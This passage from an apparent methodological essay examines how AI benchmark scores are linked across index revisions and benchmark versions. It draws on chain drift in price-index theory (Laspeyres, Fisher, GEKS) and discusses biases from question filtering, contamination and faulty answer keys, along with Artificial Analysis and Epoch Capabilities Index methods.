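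The method dates re-basings of the index to September and October 2025 and to February, July and October 2026. The version history on Artificial Analysis's methodology page suggests a cause for each. It lists versions 2.1 and 2.2 in August 2025, 3.0 in September, 4.0 in January 2026, 4.1 in June, and 4.2 and 4.3 in September. Each detected shift comes a month after one of these entries, as expected with monthly copies. So the re-basings probably had version numbers, even though the name "Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index" stayed the same. Some of these version numbers were in public use at the time. Aigazine reported scores from version 3.0, and the news site The Decoder covered the launch of version 4.0.

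The version history now has 14 entries, from "1.0-1.3" to 5.0.1, and lists added and removed benchmarks and new weights, graders and anchors. During the life of version 4.0, the company re-anchored one set of ratings, removed some tasks and replaced two graders without changing the number, so scores with the same version number were not always produced the same way. Since August 2026 it has given such changes a third digit, as in 4.1.1. A score dated only "September 2026" could come from any of five versions. The history contains no factors for converting scores between versions, and the company overwrites old results. When Artificial Analysis (2026) released 4.1.1, it moved all its published scores to the new version at once. Most of them changed by less than a point, too little to show up in a median ratio. After a larger revision, only people who saved the old scores can calculate a link.

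### One factor for every model

To join the pieces, Zhang and colleagues fit a regression to all the copies together:

ln(index of model m in copy c) = a_m + b_c + error

The model effect a_m represents the model's quality and is the same in every copy. The copy effect b_c represents any change in the scale. Because the equation is in logarithms, adding b_c multiplies every score in that copy by the same number. The method is therefore a ratio link estimated from all overlap models at once. If two copies contain the same models, the estimated factor between them is the geometric mean of the ratios of each model's scores in the two copies.

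A revision of the index does not work that way. The index is a weighted average, and one of its components, AA-Briefcase, is a rating that Artificial Analysis turns into a percentage by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. Lowering all ratings by 100 would subtract 5 points from that component and, at its weight of 15 percent, 0.75 points from nearly every model's index. Replacing a benchmark, however, affects each model differently. Version 4.3 brought in a harder edition of Terminal-Bench, a test of work at the command line, as a replacement with a weight of 10 percent. According to Artificial Analysis, GPT-6 Astra beat its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol by 19.2 points on the new test, which contributes 1.9 points to its lead on the index. Astra's overall lead over Sol grew from 4 points in version 4.2 to 6 in version 4.3.

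Published scores allow a rough test of the common factor. The version 4.0 scores in the table below come mostly from lmlearning.cn's *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index AI模型智能指数排行榜*, a Chinese copy of the leaderboard from May 31, 2026. The version 4.1 scores for the GPT-5.6 models come from Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026).

| Revision | Model | Before | After | Points lost | Share kept |
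|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 to 4.0 | GPT-5.2 | 73 | 50 | 23 | 68% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 73 | 48 | 25 | 66% |
| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 70 | 49 | 21 | 70% |
| 4.0 to 4.1 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 61 | 56 | 5 | 92% |
| | GPT-5.5 | 60 | 55 | 5 | 92% |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 46 | 11 | 81% |
| | Kimi K2.6 | 54 | 43 | 11 | 80% |
| 4.1 to 4.3 | Claude Fable 5 | 60 | 50 | 10 | 83% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 59 | 47 | 12 | 80% |
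| | GPT-5.6 Terra | 55 | 42 | 13 | 76% |
| | GPT-5.6 Luna | 51 | 38 | 13 | 75% |
| | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 42 | 26 | 16 | 62% |

Multiplying the old scores by a common factor seems to work tolerably for the first revision, but Gemini 3 Pro went from three points ahead of Claude Opus 4.5 to one point behind. No conversion formula that preserves the order of scores can reproduce that reversal. In the second revision, the Anthropic and OpenAI models lost 5 points and the other two lost 11. Four models are too few to tell whether the other two lost more because they were weaker or because they came from other developers.

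The third revision has the widest spread, and here the common factor fails clearly. Suppose someone knew only the four stronger models and wanted to recover MiMo's old score of 42 from its new score of 26. An average ratio link gives 33, an additive link 38 and a logit link 36. A straight line fitted to the four models gives 42. Fitted to all five, the line is

old score = 21.9 + 0.78 × new score

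and misses none of them by more than 0.7 points. It is slightly worse for Claude Opus 5, which it puts at 61.5. The model had actually scored 63, although on version 4.1.1 rather than 4.1.

Claude Fable 5.1 scored 53 on version 4.3, which looked like a decline from Fable 5's earlier scores. The line converts that 53 to 63 on version 4.1, three points above Fable 5. Dividing 53 by the geometric mean of the five ratios, 0.75, gives 71 instead. That estimate is too high because weaker models kept a smaller share of their scores, which makes the common factor too low for a strong model.

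The regression would reduce this error for Fable 5, because it averages that model's old and new scores, but not for Fable 5.1, which has only a new score. With just these six models and two copies, it would put Fable 5.1 about 12 percent above Fable 5, compared with 6 percent on version 4.3, where both ran on the same scale. The real regression uses hundreds of models and many more copies, so the size of its error may be quite different. The direction should be the same wherever a revision lowers weak models' scores by a larger percentage than strong models' scores, and such errors can build up over several links.

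Zhang and colleagues use the chained index as a robustness check. Their main estimates use an IRT scale fitted to the separate benchmark scores. This scale lets benchmarks differ in how sharply they distinguish models, so it does not need a common factor. Across the versions in their data, the two scales have a rank correlation of 0.99. This is good evidence that the regression puts models in nearly the right order, but a rank correlation ignores the distances between them. In the example above, the inflated gap between the two Fable models leaves their order unchanged.

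They use the chained index to identify frontier versions, defined as the top tenth of models on sale when a version appeared, because it covers every version while the IRT scale covers only 88 percent. For this they need little more than the order of the models. They also use the index to decide which rival models are comparable, meaning within 0.25 log points, or about 28 percent, of each other. That definition depends on the distances between scores, so a distorted link could move some rivals across the boundary.

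Converting scores from version 4.3 to version 5 with a single factor would be even harder. Artificial Analysis reported that the best open-weight model was 3 points behind the leader on version 4.3 and 12 points behind on version 5. A plot of the published scores would show that gap quadrupling at the revision.

Artificial Analysis launched a separate Progress Index on the same day, and describes it as an item response theory (IRT) estimate that allows comparisons between models released years apart. On its trends page, it now uses the Progress Index to plot capability over time and keeps the Intelligence Index for comparing current models.

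## The bias that chain-linking introduces

A series that spans every version of the Artificial Analysis index may need as many as 13 links. Chain-linking multiplies the links, or adds them if they are in logits, so an error in one link affects every later model. A chain can also give the wrong answer even when every score in it is exact.

### Progress out of nothing

Suppose models P, Q and R come out one after another and take the same two tests.

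| Model | Test 1 | Test 2 |
|---|---|---|
| P | 40 | 40 |
| Q | 80 | 40 |
| R | 40 | 40 |

An evaluator compares each model with its predecessor by averaging the ratios of their scores. From P to Q the ratios are 2 and 1, which average 1.5. From Q to R they are 0.5 and 1, which average 0.75. The chained result is 1.5 × 0.75 = 1.125, so R appears 12.5 percent better than P, although the two have identical scores and a direct comparison gives a ratio of 1.

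The gap between the chained and the direct comparison is chain drift. A formula avoids it if it passes the circularity test, which requires that

I(P, Q) × I(Q, R) = I(P, R)

for any three models, where I(P, Q) is the measured change from P to Q. The result must not depend on the route.

The average of ratios fails because it treats a doubling as a gain of 100 percent but a halving as a loss of only 50 percent. The chained series therefore drifts upwards whenever scores rise and then return to where they were. If later models kept alternating between Q's scores and P's, the series would double after six round trips.

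A geometric mean removes the bias in this example. The first link becomes √(2 × 1) = 1.41, the second becomes √(0.5 × 1) = 0.71, and their product is 1. Q's scores cancel out, as any intermediate model's scores will if the tests and their weights stay the same. Dividing one model's average score by another's also works here, since 60/40 × 40/60 = 1.

Drift returns when the weights change. Suppose the two tests count equally in the first link, but the index's publisher cuts the weight of test 1 to 20 percent for the second link. The geometric links are then 2^0.5 = 1.41 and 0.5^0.2 = 0.87, and R appears 23 percent better than P. If test 1 instead counted for 20 percent in the first link and 50 percent in the second, R would appear 19 percent worse.

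Retiring a test has an even larger effect, because its weight falls to zero. If the publisher drops test 1 after Q, the second link compares Q and R on test 2 alone and equals 1, so R ends up 41 percent above P. The series keeps the gains that models made on a test before its retirement but misses any later losses. Such losses are plausible if developers tune their models for the tests in the current index and then turn to the next set, so this drift probably exaggerates progress.

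Changing the overlap models can also cause drift, because a link based on strong models can differ from one based on weak models. The two links differed when the Artificial Analysis index moved from version 4.1 to 4.3.

### The Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher formulas

Price statisticians call the plain average of ratios a Carli index and the plain geometric mean a Jevons index. Neither takes account of how much people buy. The two classic weighted formulas do, but use spending from different periods:

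Laspeyres: L = Σ s₀ × (p₁ / p₀)

Paasche: P = 1 / Σ s₁ × (p₀ / p₁)

Fisher: F = √(L × P)

Here p₀ and p₁ are an item's old and new prices, s₀ and s₁ are its shares of total spending in the old and new periods, and the sums run over all items. The Laspeyres index measures how much the cost of the old basket has changed, and the Paasche index does the same for the new basket. The Fisher index is the geometric mean of the two. The closely related Törnqvist index is a geometric mean of the price ratios, weighted by each item's average share in the two periods. Economists call the Fisher and Törnqvist indexes superlative because they allow for shoppers switching to whatever has become cheaper.

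Even superlative indexes can drift. Erwin Diewert, who led the drafting of the theory volume of the IMF's *Consumer Price Index Manual* (2025), gives an example with two products. The first normally costs $1 and sells 10 units per period. In period 2 the shop halves its price and customers buy 5,000 units. In period 3 the price is back at $1, but customers have stocked up and buy only one unit. In period 4 they buy 10 again. The second product costs $1 and sells 100 units in every period.

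From period 1 to period 2, the old basket falls in cost from $110 to $105, so the Laspeyres index is 0.955. The new basket would have cost $5,100 at the old prices and costs $2,600, so the Paasche index is 0.510. The Fisher index is √(0.955 × 0.510) = 0.698. Diewert (2021), in *Scanner Data, Elementary Price Indexes and the Chain Drift Problem*, continues the calculation to period 4:

| Period | Price of product 1 | Units sold | Direct Fisher | Chained Fisher | Chained Laspeyres | Chained Paasche |
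|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1.00 | 10 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 2 | $0.50 | 5,000 | 0.698 | 0.698 | 0.955 | 0.510 |
| 3 | $1.00 | 1 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.872 | 0.512 |
| 4 | $1.00 | 10 | 1.000 | 0.979 | 1.872 | 0.512 |

Prices end where they began, but the chained Laspeyres index shows them rising 87 percent and the chained Paasche index shows them falling by almost half. The Fisher index is only 2 percent too low. It rises less than it fell because customers buy only one unit in period 3, which gives the price rise less weight than the earlier price cut. When they buy 10 units again, prices are no longer changing, so later links don't make up the difference.

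Diewert based the numbers on Dutch sales records, in which purchases of a detergent rose about a thousandfold when its price roughly halved.

### How large the drift is in price statistics

In 1983, the statistician Bohdan Szulc described the underlying problem as prices that "bounce" instead of following a trend, for example because of seasons or price wars. According to Diewert, Szulc showed how badly a chained Laspeyres index could drift. The 2004 edition of the international price manual still recommended chaining superlative indexes from month to month, because its authors did not realize that these could also drift substantially.

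Linking over shorter periods can greatly change a chained price index. Ivancic, Diewert and Fox (2009), in *Scanner Data, Time Aggregation and the Construction of Price Indexes*, used supermarket checkout records for 19 product categories from more than 100 stores in an Australian city over 65 weeks. They calculated each index from quarterly, monthly and weekly data. For toilet paper, the chained Fisher index started at 100 and ended at 100.4 with four quarterly links, 98.6 with 14 monthly links and 79.9 with 64 weekly links. The chained Laspeyres index rose by 7 percent with quarterly links and by 11,855 percent with weekly links.

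In the version published in 2011, the choice of time interval changed the estimates from chained superlative indexes by between 0.28 and 29.73 percent, depending on the category. For the other formulas, the largest difference was over 46,000 percent. Shoppers experienced no price changes of that size. The drift comes from chaining many links together when prices and purchases fluctuate from week to week.

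A much larger study, Fox, Levell and O'Connell's *Inflation measurement with high-frequency data* (2025), found the same problem over a longer period. It used the purchases of about 30,000 British households a year from 2012 to 2019, in 178 categories of groceries and household goods. A monthly chained Törnqvist index fell by 16 percent over the eight years, while a multilateral index, which compares all months with each other and is designed so that it can't drift, rose by 2.5 percent. In ten categories, the chained index fell by more than half.

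Fox and colleagues also tried linking each month to one with similar relative prices instead of to the month before. This reduced the median gap with the multilateral index only from 0.13 to 0.09 percentage points a month, which suggests that AI evaluators may not be able to avoid drift just by choosing their link models carefully.

Broad indexes drift less. Cage, Williams and Church (2021) estimated in *"Chain drift" in the Chained Consumer Price Index* that monthly chaining added 0.11 percent a year to a national index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or 2.1 percent over 18 years. This index combines whole categories of goods, so a sale on one brand of detergent hardly affects it. But of its 70 component groups, 11 percent drifted by more than a tenth. For fresh fruit, the chained index showed prices falling by 24 percent, while the direct index showed them rising by 37 percent.

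An AI index with ten benchmarks is closer in breadth to the fruit index than to the national one, but the leading models' scores mostly rise, so they bounce less than fruit prices. Cage and colleagues give an extreme example from the economist Gregory Kurtzon, in which two goods swap prices of $1 and $2 in every period. Each time, one price doubles and the other halves, so the average ratio is 1.25 and the index shows 25 percent inflation. Leading AI models can alternate in a similar way, with one better at coding and the next better at science, but the swings are much smaller. If two models trade scores of 50 and 54 on two tests, the average ratio is 1.003, a false gain of only 0.3 percent per link.

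### When price statisticians chain

The 2004 manual gives good reasons for chaining. Each month, statisticians in many countries lose 2 or 3 percent of the prices they track, so a comparison with a fixed starting month soon covers few of the products on sale. Chaining also brings the Laspeyres and Paasche indexes closer together when prices and quantities follow fairly smooth trends. If spending shares and the logarithms of price ratios both change linearly over time, a Törnqvist index passes the circularity test exactly.

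The United Nations Statistical Commission endorsed the next edition of the Consumer Price Index Manual in March 2020, according to the IMF's *Update of the Consumer Price Index Manual*. A draft chapter, the IMF's *Updating CPI Weights and Linking New to Previous CPI Series*, recommends new weights at least every five years and notes that many countries update them every year or two. In its food example, multiplying three annual links, 1.0891 × 1.0629 × 1.0687, gives a rise of 23.7 percent.

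Monthly or weekly chaining, however, can cause strong drift in superlative indexes, according to *Scanner Data*, the IMF's draft chapter on checkout records. The drift is typically downward when shops run many sales. The chapter mentions chained Jevons indexes as a simple remedy, but considers them second best because they ignore how much people buy. The case where the publisher dropped test 1 showed that they also don't solve the problem of retired items. The chapter prefers multilateral methods, which estimate all periods together.

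The IMF's 2026 draft *Guidance Note on the incorporation of alternative data sources into CPI compilation* still describes chaining as a way to cope with products that come and go. It adds that the result depends on the choice of link periods, the weights and the treatment of new and disappearing products. Chaining works best when links are infrequent and trends are steady, without large temporary swings.

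### Filtering a new benchmark against the link model

Benchmarks have further sources of bias that come from how people write and choose the questions. Suppose an early model K and a link model L took the old benchmark, and L and a later model M took the new one. With every score in logits, the chained estimate is

progress from K to M = [old(L) − old(K)] + [new(M) − new(L)]

Chain-linking adds L's score on the old benchmark and subtracts its score on the new one. If L is a strong model, both scores are higher and the effects cancel. But an error that raises only L's old score, or lowers only its new score, makes M look stronger than it is, and the opposite errors make M look weaker.

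Designers of a new benchmark want questions that current models can't answer. They often find them by testing candidate questions on a leading model and discarding many that it solves. If an evaluator then uses that model as the link, the model's score on the new benchmark is too low.

Suppose the designers start with 1,000 questions. L and M are equally able and each solve 400 of them, but they have only 280 of those in common. The designers randomly discard 250 of the 400 that L solved, which leaves 750 questions.

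- L solves the 150 that remain of its original 400, or 20 percent of the new test.
- M solves 70 percent of those 150, which is 105, and also the 120 questions that it solved and L did not. That makes 225, or 30 percent.

The difference in logits is ln(0.30/0.70) − ln(0.20/0.80) = −0.85 + 1.39 = 0.54. M therefore appears to be 0.54 logits better than L, even though the two models are equally good. If L scored 50 percent on the old benchmark, a logit link would give M a score of 63 percent.

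The size of the false gain depends on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. If M solved exactly the same questions as L, it would also score 20 percent and there would be no false gain. If their successes were unrelated, M would score 40 percent and the false gain would be 0.98 logits. Filtering against one company's model therefore probably gives rivals' models a larger false gain than the company's next model, which is likely to resemble the one used for filtering.

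Part of the effect may be luck, because L will have failed some questions that it would solve on another attempt. Running L again on the finished benchmark removes that part, but not the part that is due to L's lasting weaknesses. The better solution is to link through models that the designers did not use for filtering.

The filter behind the physics test CritPt v2 should cause much less bias, because it removed only questions that seven leading models had all solved every time. An equally able eighth model would probably solve nearly all of those too, so removing them would lower its score about as much as theirs. A filter can also make later progress look too small. This happens if designers keep a question only after the link model has solved it, perhaps to check that it has an answer, because that raises the model's score on the new test.

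### Contamination, lucky leaders and faulty answer keys

Contamination of the old benchmark also exaggerates later progress. Suppose L would score 60 percent on its real ability, but it scores 70 percent because some of the questions were in its training data. That adds 0.44 logits to old(L). On the new, clean benchmark, M is 0.5 logits ahead of L. M's equivalent score on the old benchmark should be 71 percent, but chain-linking gives 79 percent.

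Without a link, the leak would distort only the scores of models that had seen the questions. When L is the link, the leak raises the scores of M and all its successors relative to K, even if none of them ever saw a leaked question. The new benchmark can leak too. This also makes progress look larger, because later models can benefit from the leak, while L usually can't because it predates the benchmark.

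A similar bias arises when evaluators choose the leader on the old benchmark as their link, because the leader is likely to have had a lucky run. Suppose five models are equally able and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits. On average, the best of the five scores will be 0.12 logits too high. The luck is unlikely to repeat on the new benchmark, so the link adds the excess to every later model's score. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing link models before seeing their scores, or by running the leader again and using only the second score.

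Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect. Suppose a tenth of the old benchmark's questions have wrong keys and no model earns points on them. K answers 80 percent of the other questions correctly and L answers 95 percent, so they score 72 and 85.5 percent overall. L's real lead is 1.56 logits, but the measured lead is only 0.83. The new benchmark doesn't restore the missing 0.73 logits, so every later model appears too close to K.

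This error grows as models approach the ceiling. If L's successor answered 99 percent of the sound questions, its real gain over L would be 1.65 logits, but the gain calculated from its score of 89.1 would be only 0.33. Evaluators usually replace a benchmark when the leading models are close to its limit, so they tend to make the link where the distortion is greatest. If they know which keys are wrong, they can exclude those questions. If they know only how many are wrong, they can divide every score by the highest score that correct answers can earn. A score of 95 on this test would be a warning sign, since a model could earn it only by matching some of the wrong keys.

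A multiple-choice test can cause the same kind of error on the new side of the link. With four options per question, a model that knows 4 percent of the answers and guesses the rest should score 28 percent, and one that knows 20 percent should score 40 percent. The measured gap between them is 0.54 logits, but it would be 1.79 without guessing. Correcting for guessing or using open-ended questions helps when L is weak on the new test.

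Errors in opposite directions can partly cancel, but an evaluator can't rely on that, because filtering, leaked questions and faulty answer keys have unrelated causes and the size of their effects varies between benchmarks.

### How errors grow with the number of links

Random errors partly cancel in a long chain, because some links are too high and others too low. If each link has an independent error with a standard deviation of σ, the standard deviation after n links is σ√n. A bias of b in the same direction at every link adds up to nb. The two are equal when

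n = (σ / b)²

If each link adds a bias of 0.05 logits and an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.1 logits, the accumulated bias equals the typical accumulated random error after four links and exceeds it from the fifth link on.

| Links | Random error (standard deviation) | Accumulated bias |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 9 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| 16 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

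A bias of 0.05 is less than a tenth of the false gain in the filtering example, so it would be easy to miss at any single revision. It also makes the usual error bars misleading. A 95 percent confidence interval calculated from the random error alone will contain the true value about 83 percent of the time after four links, and only 48 percent of the time after 16.

Adding overlap models reduces the random error but not a bias they share. With four independent overlap models per link, the standard deviation falls from 0.1 to 0.05, and the bias equals it after one link. The extra models still improve the estimate, but error bars that reflect only random error become too narrow after fewer links. Including models from different developers, and some that designers did not use for filtering, can reduce the bias.

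The same arithmetic applies to head-to-head ratings if evaluators carry them from one generation of opponents to the next. If revisions become more frequent, a constant bias at each link adds more false progress per year, which can look like an acceleration.

### Why chain at all

Comparing every model directly with the first one avoids chain-linking, but the comparison becomes less relevant over time. In price statistics, this approach soon leaves out most of what people buy. Fox and colleagues found that products bought in January 2012 accounted for only 32 percent of spending in December 2019. Similarly, an AI benchmark written for the chatbots of 2023 covers little of what people ask agents to do in 2026.

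It also becomes harder to measure the models at all. On the mock mathematics exam in Epoch AI's data, GPT-4 and GPT-5 were already 6.9 logits apart. Models further apart than that will rarely both have informative scores on the same test. For a model that solves a share p of n questions, the standard error of its logit is approximately

SE = 1 / √(n × p × (1 − p))

The error is smallest at 50 percent and grows rapidly towards 0 and 100. Links between close neighbours can therefore be much more precise than a comparison of distant models.

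Suppose two models are 12 logits apart and an evaluator can use at most 300 questions. On a single test of medium difficulty, the weaker model would solve less than one question on average, and about half the time it would solve none, so its score would have no finite logit. The evaluator could instead add two intermediate models and use three tests of 100 questions, each with a difficulty between those of two neighbouring models. The two neighbours would then score about 12 and 88 percent on their test, and the standard error of the total gap would be 0.76 logits, which is imprecise but usable for a gap of 12.

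For models only 6 logits apart, the direct comparison is better. They would score about 5 and 95 percent on the single test, and the standard error of the difference would be 0.38 logits. With the chain of three tests, the standard error would be 0.55 logits, before counting any bias at the links.

This leads to roughly the same rule as in price statistics, which is to link only when the old test can no longer measure the new models. Small revisions need no link if the publisher moves every score to the new version at once, as Artificial Analysis did in August 2026.

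### Measuring drift with a closed loop

In 1901, the economist Correa Moylan Walsh proposed a check for chained price indexes. Statisticians add an artificial final period with the same prices and quantities as the first, then multiply all the links. The result should be 1, and any difference from 1 is drift. They already have the data, so the check takes only computing time.

For AI benchmarks, the equivalent is to run old models on the newest version, which requires new testing. Suppose a benchmark has had three versions, and evaluators ran models K and L on version 1, L and M on version 2, and M and N on version 3.

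1. Add up the chain. L beat K by 1.2 logits, M beat L by 1.0 and N beat M by 0.9, so N appears to be 3.1 logits ahead of K.
2. Run K on version 3 with the same tools and grader as N, and with an effort setting comparable to the one it used on version 1.
3. Compare K and N directly. K solves 24 of 200 questions, or 12 percent, and N solves 70 percent. Their logits are −1.99 and 0.85, a gap of 2.84.
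4. Subtract. The chain exceeds the direct comparison by 0.26 logits, or 0.13 for each of the two changes of version.

The result suggests that the chain exaggerates progress, but one old model is not enough to show it. K's score has a standard error of 0.22 logits. Retesting five models of similar strength from version 1 would cut that part of the error to about 0.10. If the two links each add a standard error of 0.1, the total is 0.17, and a drift of 0.26 would still be only about 1.5 standard errors. A convincing check needs many questions, several old models and preferably a long chain, because a steady bias builds up with each link.

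The pattern of results can help identify the cause. If L and M score lower than equally strong models on the versions they helped to link, filtering is a likely explanation. To check for contamination, an evaluator can write new questions in the style of version 1 and see whether L scores lower on them than on the originals.

The two results can differ even when the chain is right. Kurtzon distinguishes "good" drift, which reflects real changes in what people buy, from "bad" drift, which comes from a formula that fails the circularity test. Version 1 may test exam questions and version 3 long office projects. The chain then measures each step of progress on the tasks in use at the time, while the direct comparison tests both models on today's tasks. If N improved on K more in exam questions than in office work, the two results should differ. Running K and N on all three versions would show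 how much of the gap comes from the change of tasks, as long as neither model scores too close to 0 or 100 percent.

The starting point can also change the measured drift. When Cage and colleagues compared chained and direct versions of the national index, they found drift of nearly 5 percent over 18 years with December 1999 as the base, but only 0.2 percent with January 2000. An evaluator should therefore repeat the check starting from several old models released at different times. Passing it once is weak evidence anyway, because the errors from a leaked benchmark at one link and a low ceiling at another can cancel out.

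The check requires old models that evaluators can still run, and including a few open-weight models in every new version would make it routine. If evaluators find drift, it is better to publish the chained and direct results side by side, or to feed all the scores, including the retests, into a multilateral estimate. They could instead spread the correction evenly over the links, but this would be misleading if one badly filtered benchmark caused most of the drift, as it may have.

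## Estimating all models and benchmark versions together

Chain drift arises because an evaluator estimates each link separately, and the links may be inconsistent. Multilateral methods use all the comparisons at once and give every model a single number. The measured change from model P to model R is the ratio of their numbers, or the difference if the scale is in logits. It doesn't matter which models came out in between.

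### Averaging over every route

Statisticians developed GEKS, the best-known multilateral method, to compare price levels between countries, which have no natural order for a chain to follow. The letters stand for Gini, Eltető, Köves and Szulc, the last of whom also described the problem of bouncing prices. Applied to AI models, the formula is

GEKS(P, R) = ∏ₖ [I(P, k) × I(k, R)]^(1/N)

where I is an ordinary two-model comparison, N is the number of models, and ∏ₖ means multiplying the bracketed term for every model k. The result is a geometric average over all the indirect routes from P to R. P and R each take a turn as k too, so the direct comparison counts twice.

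If the comparison from R to k is the exact reverse of the one from k to R, so that I(k, R) = 1 / I(R, k), then GEKS(P, R) = G(P) / G(R), where G(P) is the geometric mean of I(P, k) over all k. Multiplying GEKS(P, Q) by GEKS(Q, R) then cancels G(Q) and leaves GEKS(P, R), so the route doesn't matter. Geometric means and Fisher indexes are reversible in this way, but the plain average of ratios is not, since it gave 1.5 on the way up and 0.75 on the way down.

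In the retired-test example, P scored 40 on both tests, and Q scored 80 on test 1 and 40 on test 2. The publisher then dropped test 1, and R scored 40 on test 2. The chain put R 41 percent above P. GEKS counts the direct comparison of R with P, which is 1, twice and the comparison through Q, which is 1.41, once. The cube root of 1.41 is 1.12, which puts R 12 percent above P. Going through Q now gives the same answer, because GEKS(P, Q) × GEKS(Q, R) = 1.26 × 0.89 = 1.12.

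If R would also have scored 40 on the discarded test, the correct answer is zero. GEKS makes all the routes give the same result, but it can't supply R's missing score on that test.

### One regression for all the scores

GEKS needs a direct comparison for every pair, and two AI models often have no test in common. The time-product-dummy method does without direct comparisons. It fits a single regression to all the prices:

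ln(price of product i in period t) = aᵢ + dₜ + error

The product effect aᵢ accounts for differences between products, such as wine costing more than bread, and the period effect dₜ accounts for the general level of prices. The price index from period 0 to period t is e^(dₜ − d₀). A product sold in only one period does not affect the index, because its own product effect fits its price exactly. Zhang and colleagues used the same kind of regression to join copies of the Artificial Analysis index.

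Item response theory leads to the same equation. If every benchmark has a slope of 1, a model with capability C should have a score on a benchmark of difficulty D that satisfies

logit(score of model m on benchmark b) = Cₘ − D_b + error

Models correspond to products, and benchmarks to periods. Only the purpose differs. A price statistician keeps the period effects and discards the product effects, while someone who studies AI progress wants the model effects and estimates the benchmark difficulties mostly to get them.

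The regression does not depend on any path, but the retired test still affects its result. Fitted to the logarithms of the scores of P, Q and R, it puts R 19 percent above P. Q's scores of 80 on test 1 and 40 on test 2 make test 2 look harder, which raises the estimate for R, who scored 40 on test 2. The regression attributes the gap between Q's scores to the difficulty of the tests, when in fact Q was just unusually good at one of them.

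### Two models with no benchmark in common

In this example, U and W never took the same benchmark:

| Model | Benchmark 1 | Benchmark 2 |
|---|---|---|
| U | 30% | – |
| V | 60% | 25% |
| X | 50% | 13% |
| W | – | 50% |

We first leave X out. V is 1.25 logits ahead of U on benchmark 1, and W is 1.10 ahead of V on benchmark 2, so W is 2.35 ahead of U. The regression predicts that W would score 82 percent on benchmark 1 and U would score 9 percent on benchmark 2. So far this is a chain with one link, and the four scores are just enough to determine the capabilities and difficulties, with no data left to check the result.

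Adding X gives a second estimate of how much harder benchmark 2 is. The difference is 1.50 logits based on V's scores and 1.90 based on X's. The regression averages these to 1.70, which raises W's estimated lead over U to 2.55.

The disagreement between V and X could be noise or a difference in slopes. V leads X by 0.41 logits on benchmark 1 but by 0.80 on benchmark 2, which suggests that benchmark 2 is about twice as steep. If so, W's 1.10-logit lead over V on benchmark 2 represents only about 0.55 units of capability, and W's total lead over U falls to 1.81. W's predicted score on benchmark 1 falls from 85 to 72 percent. The second version fits the six scores perfectly, so an evaluator would need more models with scores on both benchmarks to tell whether the slopes really differ.

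### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) fits capabilities, difficulties and slopes together:

score = σ(α[C − D])

As before, C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope α reflects how widely the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that both have a difficulty of 145.4. To raise its score from 20 to 80 percent, a model needs about 35 more points of capability on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, but about 13 on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. A benchmark with a steep slope separates similar models well, but only if their capabilities are close to its difficulty.

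The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Epoch runs 13 of the benchmarks itself, takes 32 from other organisations' leaderboards, and relies on developers' own reports for the remaining 14, most of which are older tests. When a model has been tested on a benchmark at several effort settings or with several providers, Epoch uses the highest score to capture the best the model can do. But the highest of several noisy scores is too high on average. If two settings are equally good and each score has a random error of 3 points, the higher score will exceed the true value by 1.7 points on average. Developers and leaderboards probably try more settings on famous models, which would give those models a slight advantage.

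The curve runs from 0 to 100 percent, while the scores on many benchmarks can't. Epoch corrects for this by rescaling each score:

corrected score = (score − g) / (c − g)

Here g is what a model would score by guessing and c is the highest score that correct answers can earn. On a test with four options per question, g is 25 percent, so a score of 40 becomes 20. If 43 percent of the questions on an open-ended test have errors, c is 57 percent, and a score of 40 becomes 70.

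### FrontierMath's two versions

The 43 percent figure comes from Epoch AI, which uses it as the error rate for Tiers 1–3 of the original version of FrontierMath, its collection of several hundred very hard mathematics problems. For Tier 4, which contains the hardest problems, Epoch AI uses 40 percent.

In May 2026, Epoch AI announced in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch released version 2 on June 12, after people checked the flags. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones, together 42 percent of the original 350.

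Even version 1 had changed. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch repaired two Tier 4 problems in January 2026. One had a faulty grader, so Epoch could regrade the old answers. The other had an error in the problem statement, so Epoch reran it for every model that had scored over 10 percent on Tier 4, and two versions of GPT-5.2 solved it. This was a sensible way to save money, but only models that were already doing well got a second chance.

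The ECI treats the two versions of FrontierMath as separate benchmarks, each with its own difficulty and slope. If a model has scores on both, the fit uses only the version 2 score. This discards the most direct evidence of how the versions relate. An ordinary link would rely on the models tested on both versions, whereas the index has to connect the versions through other benchmarks. But the versions share more than half of their problems, so using both scores would count much of the same evidence twice. With dozens of other benchmarks in the fit, avoiding the double count is probably worth losing that direct evidence.

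Capability estimates for models that never ran on version 2 still depend on the correction for errors. Dividing by 57 percent assumes that no model earned points on a faulty problem. But models may have given the intended answer to some of these problems, for example by correctly guessing a condition missing from the question. If the real ceiling was 65 percent, a score of 40 percent should become 62 percent instead of 70. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1, that lowers the capability estimate by about 4 points.

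### Anchors and Bayesian estimation

Epoch AI sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If c is a model's capability on the raw scale of the fit, then

ECI = 130 + 20 × (c − c_Sonnet) / (c_GPT-5 − c_Sonnet)

The two anchors therefore have no margin of error, and the uncertainty about them passes to all the other models' scores. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026 (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*), 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If new results for GPT-5 widened the raw gap between the anchors by 5 percent and changed nothing else, those 44 points would shrink to 42 and Fable 5.2 would drop to 172. Such a change has a larger effect on models further from the anchors.

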